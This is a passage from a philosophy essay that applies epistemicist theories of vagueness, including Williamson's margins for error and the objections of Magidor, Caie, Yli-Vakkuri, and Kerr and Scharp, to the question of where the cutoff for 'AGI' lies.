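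Heights lie on a line, so if each speaker prefers cutoffs for "tall" closer to her own favourite, the middle speaker's favourite will beat any other in a majority vote. Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure, so they don't lie on a line, and a vote among them may have no such winner. An epistemicist can reply that nobody votes on meanings and that usage need not treat every speaker fairly. Both points are true, but she still has no account of how such different uses combine into one meaning.

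It is more plausible that "AGI" has one cutoff for each of its senses, which is why the earlier examples kept to Mollick's definition. But it is unclear how finely to divide the senses. Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into families by what they count as an achievement, but allows for other ways of sorting them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight things that "generality" can mean in machine learning, such as the variety of the tasks, the variety of the data, and success at tasks outside the training. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) thinks that a claim about AGI is undefined until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success, and how much computing power, memory and time the system may use. If each specification gave "AGI" a separate sense, there would be infinitely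 many senses, since most of these can vary by tiny amounts.

Like MacFarlane, Endicott objects that speakers hardly ever select one exact standard, though he does not think large numbers are a problem in themselves. Calling a house "small for a family of seven" is more specific than calling it "small", but it still leaves open which houses to compare and what the family wants to do there. Mollick's definition similarly leaves open how much time or money the machine may spend on a task. Ordinary English usage may fill in the rest, but it would have to do so in great detail.

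If each speaker had her own cutoff, Huang and Marcus could both be right about Astra, though they certainly seem to contradict each other. Individual cutoffs wouldn't solve Endicott's problem either, because individual speakers also leave their standards unspecified. If a whole community's habits contain too little information to fix an exact cutoff, one person's habits are unlikely to contain enough.

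The last option is that usage doesn't select any cutoff. Supervaluationists say this, as do Braun and Sider in *Vague So Untrue*, who compare a vague word to an ambiguous one whose several meanings nobody has chosen between. Domosławski reports the epistemicist reply that it is at least as hard to see how usage could fix an exact set of permitted cutoffs as how it could select a single one. But this doesn't show that usage does either, and someone who thinks the guidance usage gives fades gradually can reject both.

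### Breaking ties

Weatherson (2003), in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, accepts that if "rich" had an exact boundary, we would not know where it was. Like Wright, he questions what could set such a boundary, because the facts about how people use the word seem too few to give it an exact meaning.

Williamson has a rule for cases where usage supports neither answer more than the other. Suppose every competent speaker refuses to call Williamson thin and also refuses to call him not thin. In a passage that Endicott quotes, Williamson says that the statement that he is thin then fails to be true, and is therefore false. On this view, a statement needs support from usage to be true, but not to be false.

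Weatherson explains how epistemicists can use an opponent's account of which statements usage makes true, which it makes false and which it leaves open. The epistemicist accepts the list of true statements and counts all the others as false.

Suppose again that usage makes "this system is AGI" false up to system 400,000 and true from system 600,000 on, and leaves the systems in between open. Under the rule, none of those is AGI, so the first AGI is system 600,000, the latest that usage allows. If Astra is one of the systems that usage leaves open, then Huang's announcement was false, and those who said "not yet" were right, even if they had no better evidence than he did.

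How much later AGI arrives depends on how common ties are. Endicott points out that if a tie requires everybody to decline to answer, or an exact balance of opinion, there may never be one. Usage would then have to settle almost every case without the rule, which Weatherson finds hard to believe. But if ties are common, people might recognise some of them. Somebody who saw that usage left system 500,000 open could apply the rule and conclude that it is not AGI. She would then know the answer in a borderline case, which epistemicists say is impossible. So epistemicists need ties to be common enough for the rule to be useful, but too hard for anyone to recognise.

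Endicott also thinks the rule is arbitrary. He considers a row of colour patches from grey to brown in which each patch is one or the other. If usage is evenly balanced for a patch in the middle, the rule makes both "it is grey" and "it is brown" false, but they can't both be false. One of the two words would have to take priority, and nothing about grey or brown determines which.

The same could happen with AGI, because Goertzel introduced the term as a contrast to narrow AI. Suppose people treat every AI system as either general or narrow. Under the rule, all the disputed systems count as narrow if "general" is the basic word. But if "narrow" is the basic word and "general" just means "not narrow", they all count as general, and AGI arrives as early as usage allows. It would be strange if the date of AGI's arrival depended on which word is basic.

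Weatherson suggests a partial defence of the rule that a statement is false unless usage makes it true. A patch on the border of red and orange might be neither, since there could be a colour in between, and perhaps some AI systems are likewise neither narrow nor general. But he finds the name "Kilimanjaro" a harder case. Usage doesn't settle exactly where the mountain ends, so it doesn't make any statement of the mountain's exact mass true. The rule therefore makes every such statement false, although the mountain must have some mass.

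The statement "The first AGI is system k" looks similar, because usage does not make it true for any k. Epistemicists can avoid the problem here by applying the rule only to statements of the form "system k is AGI" and then finding the first system that counts as AGI. Kilimanjaro has no equally simple solution, which suggests that the rule is not a general account of how vague words get exact meanings.

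### Uneven abilities

A single height can be the cutoff for "tall", but AI systems are much better at some things than at others. When the 33 researchers tested the models of the time with their battery, they found a "jagged" profile, strong in areas that depend on knowledge and critically weak at storing long-term memories. In 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also listed memory among the abilities AI still lacked, along with learning continuously from experience and avoiding basic reasoning mistakes. He expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

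To see what unevenness does to the cutoff, suppose that only two abilities matter, programming and legal work, and that each has a score from 0 to 100. Write x for the first score and y for the second. Usage might require a high enough average, or it might require a high enough score in both:

$$\frac{x+y}{2} \ge 62.3 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min(x,y) \ge 62.3$$

Suppose a system scores 90 in programming and 40 in legal work, for an average of 65. It could count as AGI under a rule that requires a minimum average, but not under one that requires a minimum score in each field. On a graph of the two scores, the border is a sloping line under the first rule and a corner under the second. Usage therefore has to fix the shape of the border as well as its position.

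Real definitions cover many more abilities. With ten abilities and ten grades each, there are ten billion possible profiles, and speakers have considered hardly any of them. This makes Weatherson's worry more serious for AGI than for a word such as "tall". Epistemicists can answer that people don't need to consider each profile, since a short definition can cover them all, as Mollick's does by referring to "most" tasks.

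But a definition of this kind also needs a way to weigh the tasks, and Majumdar argues that small changes in the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of office tasks and 30% of unfamiliar puzzles, and has to succeed at 70% of all tasks to count as AGI. If 70% of the tasks are office tasks, it passes. If only 65% are, it fails:

$$0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.72$$

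$$0.65 \times 0.90 + 0.35 \times 0.30 = 0.69$$

When the test is an overall success rate, replacing 5% of the tasks can change the rate by at most 5 percentage points, so it can affect whether a system passes only if the system is near the cutoff. A system that succeeded at 95% of the tasks would pass with either mix. But for systems near the cutoff, usage would have to determine exactly how common each kind of task is.

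Because abilities are uneven, a newer model can also lose the AGI status its predecessor had. If a company retrains a system and it gets better at programming but worse at legal work, it may fall below the threshold. People might still call the new model more capable because they care more about programming. This is not paradoxical, since the new model is worse at something that matters.

### A boundary in scattered pieces

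Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, tries to keep bivalence without any sharp border. Applied to AGI, this proposal has the strange consequence that a system could fail to qualify even though it was better at everything than one that did.

Epistemicists usually assume that if a speed is fast, every higher speed is fast too. Watson drops this assumption. He imagines wallpaper that fades from black on the left to white on the right, printed by a machine that can print only black dots and white dots. From a distance the middle looks grey. Up close, the black and white dots are mixed together, so no line separates them. If the dots were infinitely small, a magnifying glass would not reveal them.

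Watson thinks vague words are like this wallpaper. People apply them reliably in clear cases but erratically in borderline ones, where the same speaker may even change her mind about the same thing. Since use determines meaning, he expects the meaning to be just as erratic in borderline cases. Every borderline statement is true or false, but the true ones are scattered among the false ones. Nobody can know which is which, because each borderline man who is bald is very similar to others who are not.

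The basic argument for a cutoff still holds for the series of systems, so somewhere a system that is not AGI comes just before one that is. But there may be many such places, because the argument that there is only one assumed that every system after the first AGI is also AGI.

Suppose four new models appear one after another, each better at everything than the last. All four are borderline, and their chances of being AGI are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If these chances are independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one model is AGI and a later, better one is not.

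The proposal is attractive because it fits Altman's view that there is no clear line between the time before AGI and the time after it, and because it explains why a small improvement never seems to matter. Watson thinks we are right to believe that speeds slightly different from a fast one are also fast, provided we mean this the way we mean "dogs bark", which is true even though some dogs don't.

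It does not entirely get rid of the first AGI, however. Watson can say there is no shortest tall person, because heights vary continuously and there could always be a slightly shorter person who is still tall. But companies release only a finite number of models, so if any of them are AGI, one of them was the first. Its release date would be less important than people expect, because the next few models might not be AGI.

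The reversals are the main difficulty. If one system is at least as good as another at everything, and the weaker one is as good as most experts at most tasks, then surely the stronger one is too. Epistemicists and supervaluationists both normally accept such connections, as Domosławski notes, and planning depends on them. Watson can still say that if a system is *clearly* AGI, any better system clearly is too, and that nobody will ever know of a particular reversal. But it is odd to defend a theory of what words mean on the grounds that nobody will detect its errors.

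His reason for expecting reversals is not compelling either, because behaviour that is erratic in individuals can be orderly across a group. Individual voters change their minds unpredictably, yet the share of a large population that supports a party may change smoothly. Similarly, the share of speakers who would call a system AGI might rise steadily as systems improve, even if each speaker wavered. If meaning depended on that share, there could be a single cutoff.

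Watson pictures the facts about meaning as the verdicts of an imaginary jury of ideally competent speakers, who consider every possible use of a vague word in its context. A statement is false if the jurors agree that it is false, and true otherwise. This reverses Williamson's default and would favour an early arrival of AGI. It also raises Endicott's problem again. If the jury cannot agree that "this system is AGI" is false, or that "this system is not AGI" is false, then both are true, which is a contradiction. To avoid this, Watson would have to say which of the two statements the jury judges.

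### A natural kind, or nothing at all

Perhaps usage and nature together fix the cutoff for "AGI", as they do for "water". General intelligence might be a natural kind, a category whose boundary does not depend on how people talk about it. If one mechanism made human thinking flexible, "AGI" could refer to artificial systems with the same mechanism. Scientists might then find out where AGI begins, so the cutoff would not be unknowable. One sign of a natural kind would be many abilities arriving together. For example, if a single advance gave AI systems lasting memory, continuous learning and reliable reasoning at once, it would be reasonable to suspect a common source.

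The evidence so far suggests that "AGI" doesn't name a natural kind. Aguilera Briones says the measures proposed by DeepMind, the 33 researchers and Chollet are three different quantities rather than three estimates of one. There could still be a natural kind, since today's systems may be uneven because they lack its mechanism altogether. But even discovering that mechanism might not produce an exact cutoff. Chollet's efficiency at learning is probably the best candidate for something scientists could find and measure, but it comes in degrees, so they would still have to say how efficient a system must be to count as AGI.

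In Mollick's sense, a machine that matched the experts by some entirely different mechanism would qualify anyway.

At the other extreme, the philosopher Shannon Vallor claims that "AGI" refers to nothing real. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote Mueller, who similarly calls it "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". Such claims have two possible readings, with different consequences for epistemicism.

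If "AGI" has no meaning, then "Astra is AGI" is meaningless too, and bivalence does not apply to it. But the word could have a meaning that nothing fits. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. The word had a meaning, but there is no such substance, so any statement that a piece of wood contains phlogiston is false. If "AGI" is like "phlogiston", then "Astra is AGI" is false, and so is the same claim about any better system. The series would then have no cutoff, because even its last member would not be AGI.

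Some definitions of "AGI" may well be impossible to meet. Majumdar argues that no system could solve every problem, since some problems are provably beyond any computer. He adds that people aren't general in this sense either, since they fail at large sums that machines do easily. But his argument doesn't rule out AGI as Mollick defines it. A system that outperformed every expert at every task one can do with a computer would qualify, whether or not "general intelligence" refers to anything real.

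### When usage drifts

Even if a sense of "AGI" has one exact cutoff today, it may have a different one in a few years. Musser reports that the term's meaning has slipped since the days when only technical papers used it. Self-understanding, which Goertzel included, has largely disappeared from the definitions. Altman has offered a definition that only requires AGI to tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, which jasmi.news calls particularly weak. If semantic plasticity holds, such changes move the cutoff, though nobody can say exactly how far.

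The date of AGI's arrival therefore depends on two speeds. Suppose the best system scores s, the cutoff is c, systems improve by v points a year and the cutoff rises by d points a year. If v is greater than d, the best system reaches the cutoff after

$$t = \frac{c-s}{v-d}$$

years. With a gap of 10 points and progress of 8 points a year, this takes 15 months if the cutoff stays where it is. If people relax their standards and the cutoff falls by 2 points a year, it takes one year. If they become harder to impress and the cutoff rises by 3 points a year, it takes two. If the cutoff rises by 8 points a year, the best system never reaches it, however good it gets.

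A system can also come to count as AGI without changing. Suppose Astra falls just short of the cutoff in 2026, and by 2028 people use "AGI" a little more loosely. The sentence "Astra is AGI" could then be false in 2026 and true in 2028, with no change to the model. Denying the sentence in 2026 and asserting it in 2028 would not be contradictory, because the meaning of "AGI" would have changed.

Announcements are part of usage, so they can help change the cutoff. If enough people follow Brockman and Huang in calling Astra AGI, the cutoff may fall until Astra is above it. The two men would then have helped make their sentence true, even if it was false when they first said it.

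## Whether margins for error explain our ignorance

Even if usage gives "AGI" one exact cutoff in Mollick's sense, Williamson has to explain why nobody could ever know where it is. The most serious objections to his explanation come from philosophers who don't much object to the cutoff itself. Domosławski, who defends epistemicism, thinks Williamson has left most of these objections unanswered.

The explanation is that knowledge requires a margin for error, and that people could easily have used "AGI" slightly differently, which would have put the cutoff somewhere else. The examples about AGI are again adapted or invented.

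### What counts as a similar case

Mario Gómez-Torrente argued that Williamson equivocates when he defends margins, using a key expression in two different senses. One such expression could be "a similar case". In the example of the distant tree, a similar case is one with a slightly shorter tree, which the observer could mistake for the real one. Engineers who have measured every system exactly will not mistake system 500,000 for system 499,999, so for them a similar case has to be one in which the system is the same but "AGI" means something slightly different. The tree example gives no reason to think that knowledge requires a margin for differences in meaning.

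An epistemicist can avoid the equivocation by deriving the margin from differences in meaning alone, as the four-step proof did. But the explanation then depends entirely on metalinguistic safety, the requirement that a sentence one accepts could not easily have expressed a falsehood.

Gómez-Torrente thought that margins for differences in meaning were compatible with epistemicism being false. Magidor and Kearns likewise hold that even if knowledge did require metalinguistic safety, it would not follow that cutoffs are unknowable. For example, anyone who has read that a system scored 64 knows that it scored at least 62.3, and no change in how people use "AGI" could have made the sentence "this system scored at least 62.3" false. If being AGI just is scoring at least 62.3, that reader seems to know the same fact that "this system is AGI" states.

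Williamson would answer that an engineer can know the fact that makes a system AGI in one set of words and not in another, as somebody might know that a plant is furze without knowing that it is gorse. He grants that we often want to ignore the wording when we talk about knowledge, but he thinks the wording matters when we talk about vagueness. This is a fair answer, though it makes our ignorance look less important, because the engineers may know every fact about the system, including the one that makes it AGI, except that "AGI" refers to that fact.

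### Too many levels of knowledge

Gómez-Torrente also argued that margins for error have an unacceptable consequence, the limit on knowing that one knows. A derivation shows which assumptions produce it. Take one careful reasoner, let K stand for "she knows that", and start from the margin principle of the four-step proof:

$$K\,A(k) \rightarrow A(k-1)$$

We also assume that she knows this principle, knows that she knows it, and so on, and that she knows whatever follows from what she knows.

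1. Suppose she knows that she knows that system k is AGI.
2. She also knows that if she knows that system k is AGI, then system k − 1 is AGI.
3. Putting these together, she knows that system k − 1 is AGI.
4. By the margin principle, system k − 2 is AGI.

Two levels of knowledge about system k therefore guarantee that the system two places earlier is AGI, and each further level extends this by one place:

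$$K^n A(k) \rightarrow A(k-n)$$

The last system in the series, number 1,000,001, outperforms every expert. With a margin of one system, if an observer could truthfully add "I know that" to "it is AGI" 1,000,001 times, this would imply that system 0, the 2019 language model, is AGI. With a margin of 10,000 systems, adding it a hundred times would imply that system 1 is AGI, which is just as absurd.

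Williamson accepts that there is a limit, even in the clearest cases. Someone who finds this incredible could instead reject the assumption that she knows the margin principle. Williamson makes a similar assumption about somebody looking at a crowd, namely that she knows that if there are exactly n people in it, then she does not know that there are not exactly n − 1.

*Intransitivity and Vagueness* rejects that assumption with the example of a robot that estimates how many grains of sugar there are. Suppose its sensor can be wrong by up to four grains, and that it divides the estimate by ten and rounds down. Sixteen grains can then produce a reading of 2, since the estimate can be as high as 20, but fifteen cannot, since the estimate can be at most 19. So when there are sixteen grains, a reading of 2 can rule out fifteen without any margin for error.

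The sensor can do this only because its largest possible error is exact and known. Nobody knows the largest possible error in speakers' judgements about AGI, so it remains plausible that the reasoner needs a margin of at least one system and knows that she does. It is less plausible that she knows that she knows this, and so on through a million levels. If margins limit how many times she can add "I know that" to other claims, they may do the same for the margin principle. Either way, the derivation does not refute Williamson, because it commits him to a limit on somebody's knowledge of her own knowledge, and that limit seems tolerable.

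### Knowledge in lucky words

Magidor and Kearns's main argument is more damaging. For most of their discussion, they accept that vague words have exact cutoffs, but they use a series of cases to argue that a belief can fail the test of metalinguistic safety and still be knowledge.

Suppose an industry body has set "expert level" at a score of 60. A team of engineers know this when they begin a month of testing with no outside contact. While they are away, a proposal to raise the standard to 70 fails by a single vote. The engineers find that their system scores 65 and report that it is at expert level.

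The engineers' sentence is true. If one vote had gone the other way, they would still have written it, but it would have been false, assuming that their words follow the standard in force. So the sentence fails the test. Yet it is natural to say that they knew their system was at expert level, because they had measured it properly and learned the standard from a reliable source, and the standard had not changed.

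Williamson could insist that the engineers did not know, or deny that the vote could "easily" have gone the other way. Neither reply is attractive, since the vote could hardly have been closer. A better reply is that the engineers had another way of knowing what "expert level" meant, because they had read the standard. Someone who guesses the cutoff for AGI has read no such standard. Perhaps people need metalinguistic safety only when they have no other way of knowing a word's exact meaning.

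This reply keeps the verdict about AGI but weakens the explanation. If the guesser lacks knowledge because she has no grounds for her guess, it no longer matters that people could easily have used "AGI" differently, because her guess would be just as groundless if usage had been stable. Explaining why guesses are not knowledge also does not show that nobody could find a better method.

Diagonalized epistemicism is an attempt to do without metalinguistic safety. It accepts that people can know something even if their words were lucky to express a truth, and it looks for the ignorance elsewhere. Take a system that scores 64, with the cutoff at 62.3, and suppose that slightly stricter usage would have put the cutoff at 65. "This system is AGI" then has the following truth values:

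| Meaning of "this system is AGI" | In the actual situation | In the situation with stricter usage |
|---|---|---|
| its actual meaning (at least 62.3) | true | true |
| its meaning under stricter usage (at least 65) | false | false |

Each row describes a claim that does not depend on how people talk. The claim that the sentence is true *as people use it* does depend on that, and its truth values lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. It is true in the actual situation and false in the other. A natural way to develop the repair is to say that nobody can know this diagonal claim in a borderline case. An ordinary margin for error explains why, because the same claim could easily have been false. Someone may even know that the system is AGI without knowing the diagonal claim.

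The philosopher who proposed this repair also argued against it, and there are other grounds for doubting it. The repair comes close to changing the subject, because epistemicists wanted to show that nobody can know which system is the first AGI, and the diagonal claim is about an English sentence. A Japanese engineer who wonders whether the same system counts as AGI seems to be ignorant of the same thing, though she may never have heard the English sentence. The example of the vote is also a problem for the repair. The engineers seem to know both that their system is at expert level and that the words "expert level" apply to it. The second belief could easily have been false too, so the ordinary margin fails in the same case.

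### When "refers" and "believes" shift too

If tiny changes in usage move the cutoff for "AGI", they also affect what people mean when they report one another's words and beliefs. Brockman believed in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI. Suppose that by 2028 the cutoff has moved by a tenth of a point. Anyone who then says "Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI" uses "AGI" in its new sense, and strictly speaking Brockman never believed that. Either nearly all such reports are false, or a report can be true when the meanings match only roughly. The second option is much more plausible, but then "believed" has to allow for some exact amount of mismatch, and that amount could presumably also have been slightly different.

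John Hawthorne thought that words for meaning could not shift in this way. Magidor sets out Hawthorne's argument about "refers". Suppose people could easily have used "refers" for a slightly different relation, refers*, and that the name "Astra" would then have referred to the model without referring* to it. People would still have said "'Astra' refers to Astra", but they would have meant that the name refers* to the model, which would have been false. Yet everybody knows such trivial sentences to be true, and on Williamson's account nobody could know this if the sentences could so easily have been false. Hawthorne concluded that "refers" cannot shift.

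Magidor found a gap in this argument. "Refers" could have had a slightly different meaning that still matched real reference in the situation where people were speaking and differed from it only in some other situation. Trivial sentences would then be true wherever people said them, even though the meaning of "refers" had shifted.

Magidor still thinks Hawthorne was onto something. Williamson says it is borderline which property a vague word refers to, so he needs some expression in the sentence "'AGI' refers to scoring at least 62.3" to be semantically plastic, and he chooses "refers". Magidor answers that the sentence could easily have been false even if "refers" had kept its meaning. If I point at one dog and name it Fido, I could easily have pointed at another. "Fido" would then have referred to a different dog, but "refers" would have meant what it means now. If someone doesn't know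 which dog I named, their ignorance has nothing to do with vagueness.

She concludes that epistemicists should accept all three of these claims, which are adapted here from ones about "tall". A statement is "definite" if vagueness is no obstacle to knowing it.

1. It is definite that "AGI" refers to scoring at least 62.3.
2. It is definite that if "AGI" refers to scoring at least 62.3, then a system is AGI just in case it scores at least 62.3.
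3. It is not definite that a system is AGI just in case it scores at least 62.3.

Together these claims violate a principle that nearly every theory of vagueness accepts, including Williamson's. With D for "it is definite that", the principle is:

$$(D\,p \land D(p \rightarrow q)) \rightarrow D\,q$$

Giving it up would be awkward for epistemicists, who present the simplicity of their logic as an advantage. It would also mean that ordinary reasons explain why people don't know what "AGI" refers to, while vagueness explains why they don't know where AGI begins, even though anyone who learned the term's reference could immediately work out the threshold.

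Michael Caie raised a related problem about what "definite" means. Yli-Vakkuri describes two accounts that Caie considered, both of which involve situations where people use words slightly differently. On the "otherworldly" account, a sentence is definite if, in every such situation, what it would have meant there would have been true there. The "actualistic" account instead requires that what the sentence would have meant in each situation be true of things as they actually are.

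Suppose again that the cutoff is 62.3 and could easily have been 65. System Alpha scores 64. System Beta scores 80, but a hardware fault in training could easily have left it at 40.

| Sentence | Should it be definite? | Otherworldly account | Actualistic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha is AGI | no | no | no |
| Beta is AGI | yes | no | yes |
| "AGI" applies to Alpha if and only if Alpha is AGI | yes | yes | no |

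The otherworldly account gives the wrong result for Beta because the hardware fault, which is unrelated to vagueness, would have made the sentence false. The actualistic account gives the wrong result for the truism in the last row. With stricter usage, that sentence would have meant that "AGI" applies to Alpha if and only if Alpha scores at least 65. This is false, because "AGI" as actually used applies to Alpha, which scores less than 65. Caie thought that both accounts had crippling defects and doubted that anyone could define borderline cases by our inability to notice small differences in usage.

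Given the table, one compromise is to use the otherworldly account but consider only situations that differ solely in usage. Beta then scores 80 in all of them, so all three verdicts are correct. This is close to Williamson's original proposal, but it fails for more complicated sentences that are partly about usage.

### Williamson's reply to Yli-Vakkuri

Yli-Vakkuri found a sentence of this kind. Adapted to AGI, it is "if people use words in manner U, then Alpha is AGI", where U is a complete and precise description of how people actually use words. "If" has its standard meaning in logic here, so the sentence is false only when people use words in manner U and Alpha is not AGI.

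The sentence "If people use words in manner U, then Alpha is AGI" is true but seems unknowable, because somebody who knew it, and also knew that people use words in manner U, could work out that Alpha is AGI. But no slight difference in usage could have made the sentence false. If people had still used words in manner U, "AGI" would have meant what it actually means, and the sentence would have been true. If they had used words differently, the "if" part would have been false, which also makes the sentence true. So on the simplest version of the margin-for-error explanation, nothing prevents people from knowing it.

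In his reply, Williamson gives up the simplest version, which he compares to a scientific model that starts by treating two factors as independent. The two factors here are the facts a sentence describes and the meanings of its words. They are independent when the sentence is about Alpha's abilities, but not when it also mentions how people use words. He would rather refine the model for such sentences than discard it.

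His first refinement explains complicated sentences through their parts. Given that the description of usage is definite, the whole sentence is borderline exactly when "Alpha is AGI" is borderline. Differences in usage can explain why the short sentence is borderline, and therefore why the longer one is too.

That still does not explain why a person who believes the long sentence fails to know it, since her belief could not easily have been false. Williamson returns to the case of people who believe a theorem on a hunch and could easily have picked a false mathematical sentence instead. Similarly, if usage had been slightly stricter, in manner V, somebody like our believer would have used the same method to reach the false belief that "if people use words in manner V, then Alpha is AGI". So her actual belief is true only by luck.

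This works for the example, but it requires counting errors about other claims against her belief, and it is hard to say which other claims are relevant. In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao tests the existing answers on one belief that is true by luck and another that is knowledge, and argues that all of them get both cases wrong. If he is right, Williamson's reply depends on a theory of knowledge that nobody has yet worked out.

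Williamson admits an exception, imagining creatures whose nature makes them accept the sentence about manner U and never any similar sentence about another manner. They could not easily have gone wrong, so perhaps they know it. If they also knew every detail of their own usage, they could infer that Alpha is AGI, and Alpha would not be a borderline case for them. It would still be one for us, he says, because we use the word differently, even if it happens to mean the same thing. On this account, the cutoff is unknowable for beings who form their beliefs roughly as we do, but other possible minds might know it.

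### Domosławski's defence

Domosławski answers some of these critics by pointing out that shifting meanings are a problem for other theories too, since the reasons for expecting the shifts don't depend on epistemicism. Supervaluationists, for example, should expect small changes in usage to alter which ways of making "AGI" precise are acceptable, so they too have to explain how a report from 2028 can get Brockman's belief right. This is a good reply to the puzzle about reports, which therefore gives no reason to prefer a rival theory. But it doesn't answer the objection that people can know something even when it is partly luck that their words mean what they do, since only epistemicists use shifting meanings to explain why we don't know where a cutoff is.

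He also develops what he calls factor-relative safety. Several factors can make a belief unsafe, and he wants a general account of when a belief is unsafe because of one in particular, such as a shift in meaning. He adds that anyone who dislikes saying that one belief has different contents in different situations can speak instead of a counterpart belief, which plays the corresponding role in the other situation.

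A puzzle from the philosopher Adam Sennet tests this approach. Suppose an engineer knows every detail of how people use "AGI" and how usage fixes its meaning. Whenever other people use the word slightly more strictly, she uses it more loosely, by just enough to keep the cutoff at 62.3. The cutoff then couldn't easily have been different. But other speakers wouldn't notice, and "AGI" would seem just as vague to them. They would hesitate over the same systems and be no better at finding the cutoff.

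Epistemicists could reply that the engineer might easily not have existed, or might have made a mistake, so the cutoff could still easily have been elsewhere. But one can add to the story that she was bound to succeed. Epistemicists could then say that "AGI" would no longer be vague, although nobody could tell the difference. That is consistent, but it makes vagueness depend on something unconnected with how speakers experience the word. Or they could explain the other speakers' ignorance as Williamson explains hunches, by saying that somebody who guesses 62.3 could just as easily have guessed 62.4. This seems the most natural answer, but it does not involve shifting meanings.

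Domosławski does not claim to have solved every such problem, and Yli-Vakkuri called his own work only a start on them. Williamson's explanation is therefore still a research programme. It explains convincingly why somebody who guesses a cutoff correctly does not know it, but its account of why nobody could do better than guess is much less secure.

### If the explanation fails

These objections give no reason to doubt that the cutoff exists, because the argument for it did not depend on Williamson's explanation of why we don't know where it is.

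An epistemicist might instead explain our ignorance with Roy Sorensen's suggestion that in borderline cases nothing makes the true statement true, so nothing could lead anyone to it. On this view nobody could know that Alpha is AGI, even if usage could not easily have been different. But the view is hard to reconcile with the idea that usage fixes the cutoff, and with the vagueness of "borderline" itself.

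Epistemicists also can't show that we are ignorant about borderline systems just by pointing out that people hesitate over them. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is pretty full. We don't want to say yes or no, but this seems quite unlike our reluctance to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, because we know exactly how full the glass is and have no idea about the aliens. People who had every test result for Alpha might hesitate in the same way as they do over the glass.

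Without a working explanation of our ignorance, an epistemicist can still say that some system in the series is the first AGI, that nobody now knows which, and that guessing will not help. But she is not justified in claiming that nobody could ever find out, because she has not ruled out a better method, such as a sufficiently detailed study of how people use the term "AGI".

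## Whether complete records of usage could reveal the cutoff

Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, argue that people are becoming able to study usage in enough detail to find the cutoffs of vague words. To sell advertising, companies such as Google and Facebook already collect vast amounts of data on what people write, say and do, and they use machine learning to find patterns in it. When Williamson published his theory in 1994, it seemed safe to assume that nobody would ever have such records. Kerr and Scharp's examples are mostly colours and plants, so applying their argument to AGI again means adapting it.

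Whether complete records of usage could reveal the cutoff depends largely on who cannot know it, and for how long. Kerr and Scharp interpret epistemicists as saying that humans lack the means to find it, just as humans lack the means to travel to another solar system. What people have the means to do changes over time. For example, Bill Gates could use Microsoft Word, which did not exist in Leibniz's time.

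They base this reading on a passage where Williamson allows that a being with far greater powers than ours might know whether a borderline person is thin. He neither asserts nor denies it, because he considers the abilities of creatures outside the community of speakers "simply not to the point". The passage concerns other beings, so it doesn't show that he would expect people with better instruments to succeed. In his reply to Yli-Vakkuri, Williamson still says that ignorance in borderline cases is unavoidable. But his reasons for this may not hold forever. Kerr and Scharp find four in his book: nobody knows the overall pattern of usage, usage could easily have been slightly different, nobody knows how usage fixes a meaning, and usage contains mistakes.

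### The record of how people use "AGI"

Most uses of "tall" over the centuries were spoken and never recorded. "AGI" is about as well documented as a word can be, because it dates from 1997, people use it largely in writing, and much of that writing is online.

Usage in the epistemicist's sense includes what people would have said about systems that nobody has built, and even a complete collection of records would not show this. Researchers could describe such a system's results to people and record whether they would call it AGI. They could not ask every speaker about a million systems, but they might be able to predict the rest from a good sample. Kerr and Scharp likewise expect that a catalogue of part of our usage will support reliable generalisations about the rest.

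Records of how people use "AGI" are less helpful for Mollick's sense of the term, because its cutoff depends on "expert", "most" and "as good as". People usually use those words in speech, so the records of their use are nearly as incomplete as those for "tall". More data would remove most of this obstacle, and there is no reason to think the rest is permanent.

### If people had used the word slightly differently

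In his main argument, about margins for error, Williamson claims that the cutoff could easily have been elsewhere without anybody noticing. Kerr and Scharp reply that meanings are much more stable than he thinks. Linguists test their theories of meaning on a small part of usage, chiefly speakers' judgements about which sentences follow from each other, contradict each other or mean the same. For example, the philosopher Donald Davidson built a theory of action sentences that explains why "he buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight" implies "he buttered the bread in the kitchen". On this view, "break" would have a different meaning if speakers accepted "Heather broke the window" but not "the window broke". That would take a massive change in how people talk, so it could not easily have happened.

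But such judgements don't fix a cutoff. Two communities could agree that any system better at everything than an AGI is itself AGI, and that no pocket calculator is AGI, even if AGI begins at 62.3 in one community and at 65 in the other. If only these judgements mattered, neither community's word would have an exact cutoff, and a machine would have no cutoff to find. Kerr and Scharp also consider how speakers classify things, but they say only substantial differences in classification change a word's meaning, and the two communities differ very little.

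One answer to a similar objection is that linguists' theories do assign each word an exact set of things it applies to. But a linguist can theorize that "AGI" applies to every system above a threshold without specifying the threshold. Domosławski (2022) also argues that large changes in usage consist of tiny ones, so the tiny ones should matter too.

Kerr and Scharp could give a better reply that accepts all this. A cutoff that could easily have been elsewhere is unknowable only to people who would not have noticed the difference. Someone can learn the temperature from a thermometer even if it could easily have been a degree warmer, because the thermometer would then have read a degree higher. Similarly, a machine that measured usage and correctly calculated the cutoff from it would have given a slightly higher figure if usage had been slightly stricter. So more data would remove this obstacle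 too, if somebody knew how to do the calculation.

### From usage to a cutoff

Williamson says that no algorithm derives meaning from use. In particular, the line between truth and falsity need not fall where most speakers agree, or where all of them do. According to Sorensen's encyclopedia entry on vagueness, Williamson compares the threshold to long-term weather, which a butterfly's wings can alter. The comparison is only partly apt. If the cutoff depended on usage that chaotically, a tiny change in usage could move it a long way, and nobody could be sure even of clear cases unless the cutoff stayed within a known range, as the weather does.

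The linguist Christopher Kennedy wrote in 2011 that changes in speakers' dispositions can move the boundary of a vague word in ways too complicated to calculate. Kerr and Scharp answer that this may have been true in 2011. But faster computers help only if we know which rule to apply, and the data do not include that rule.

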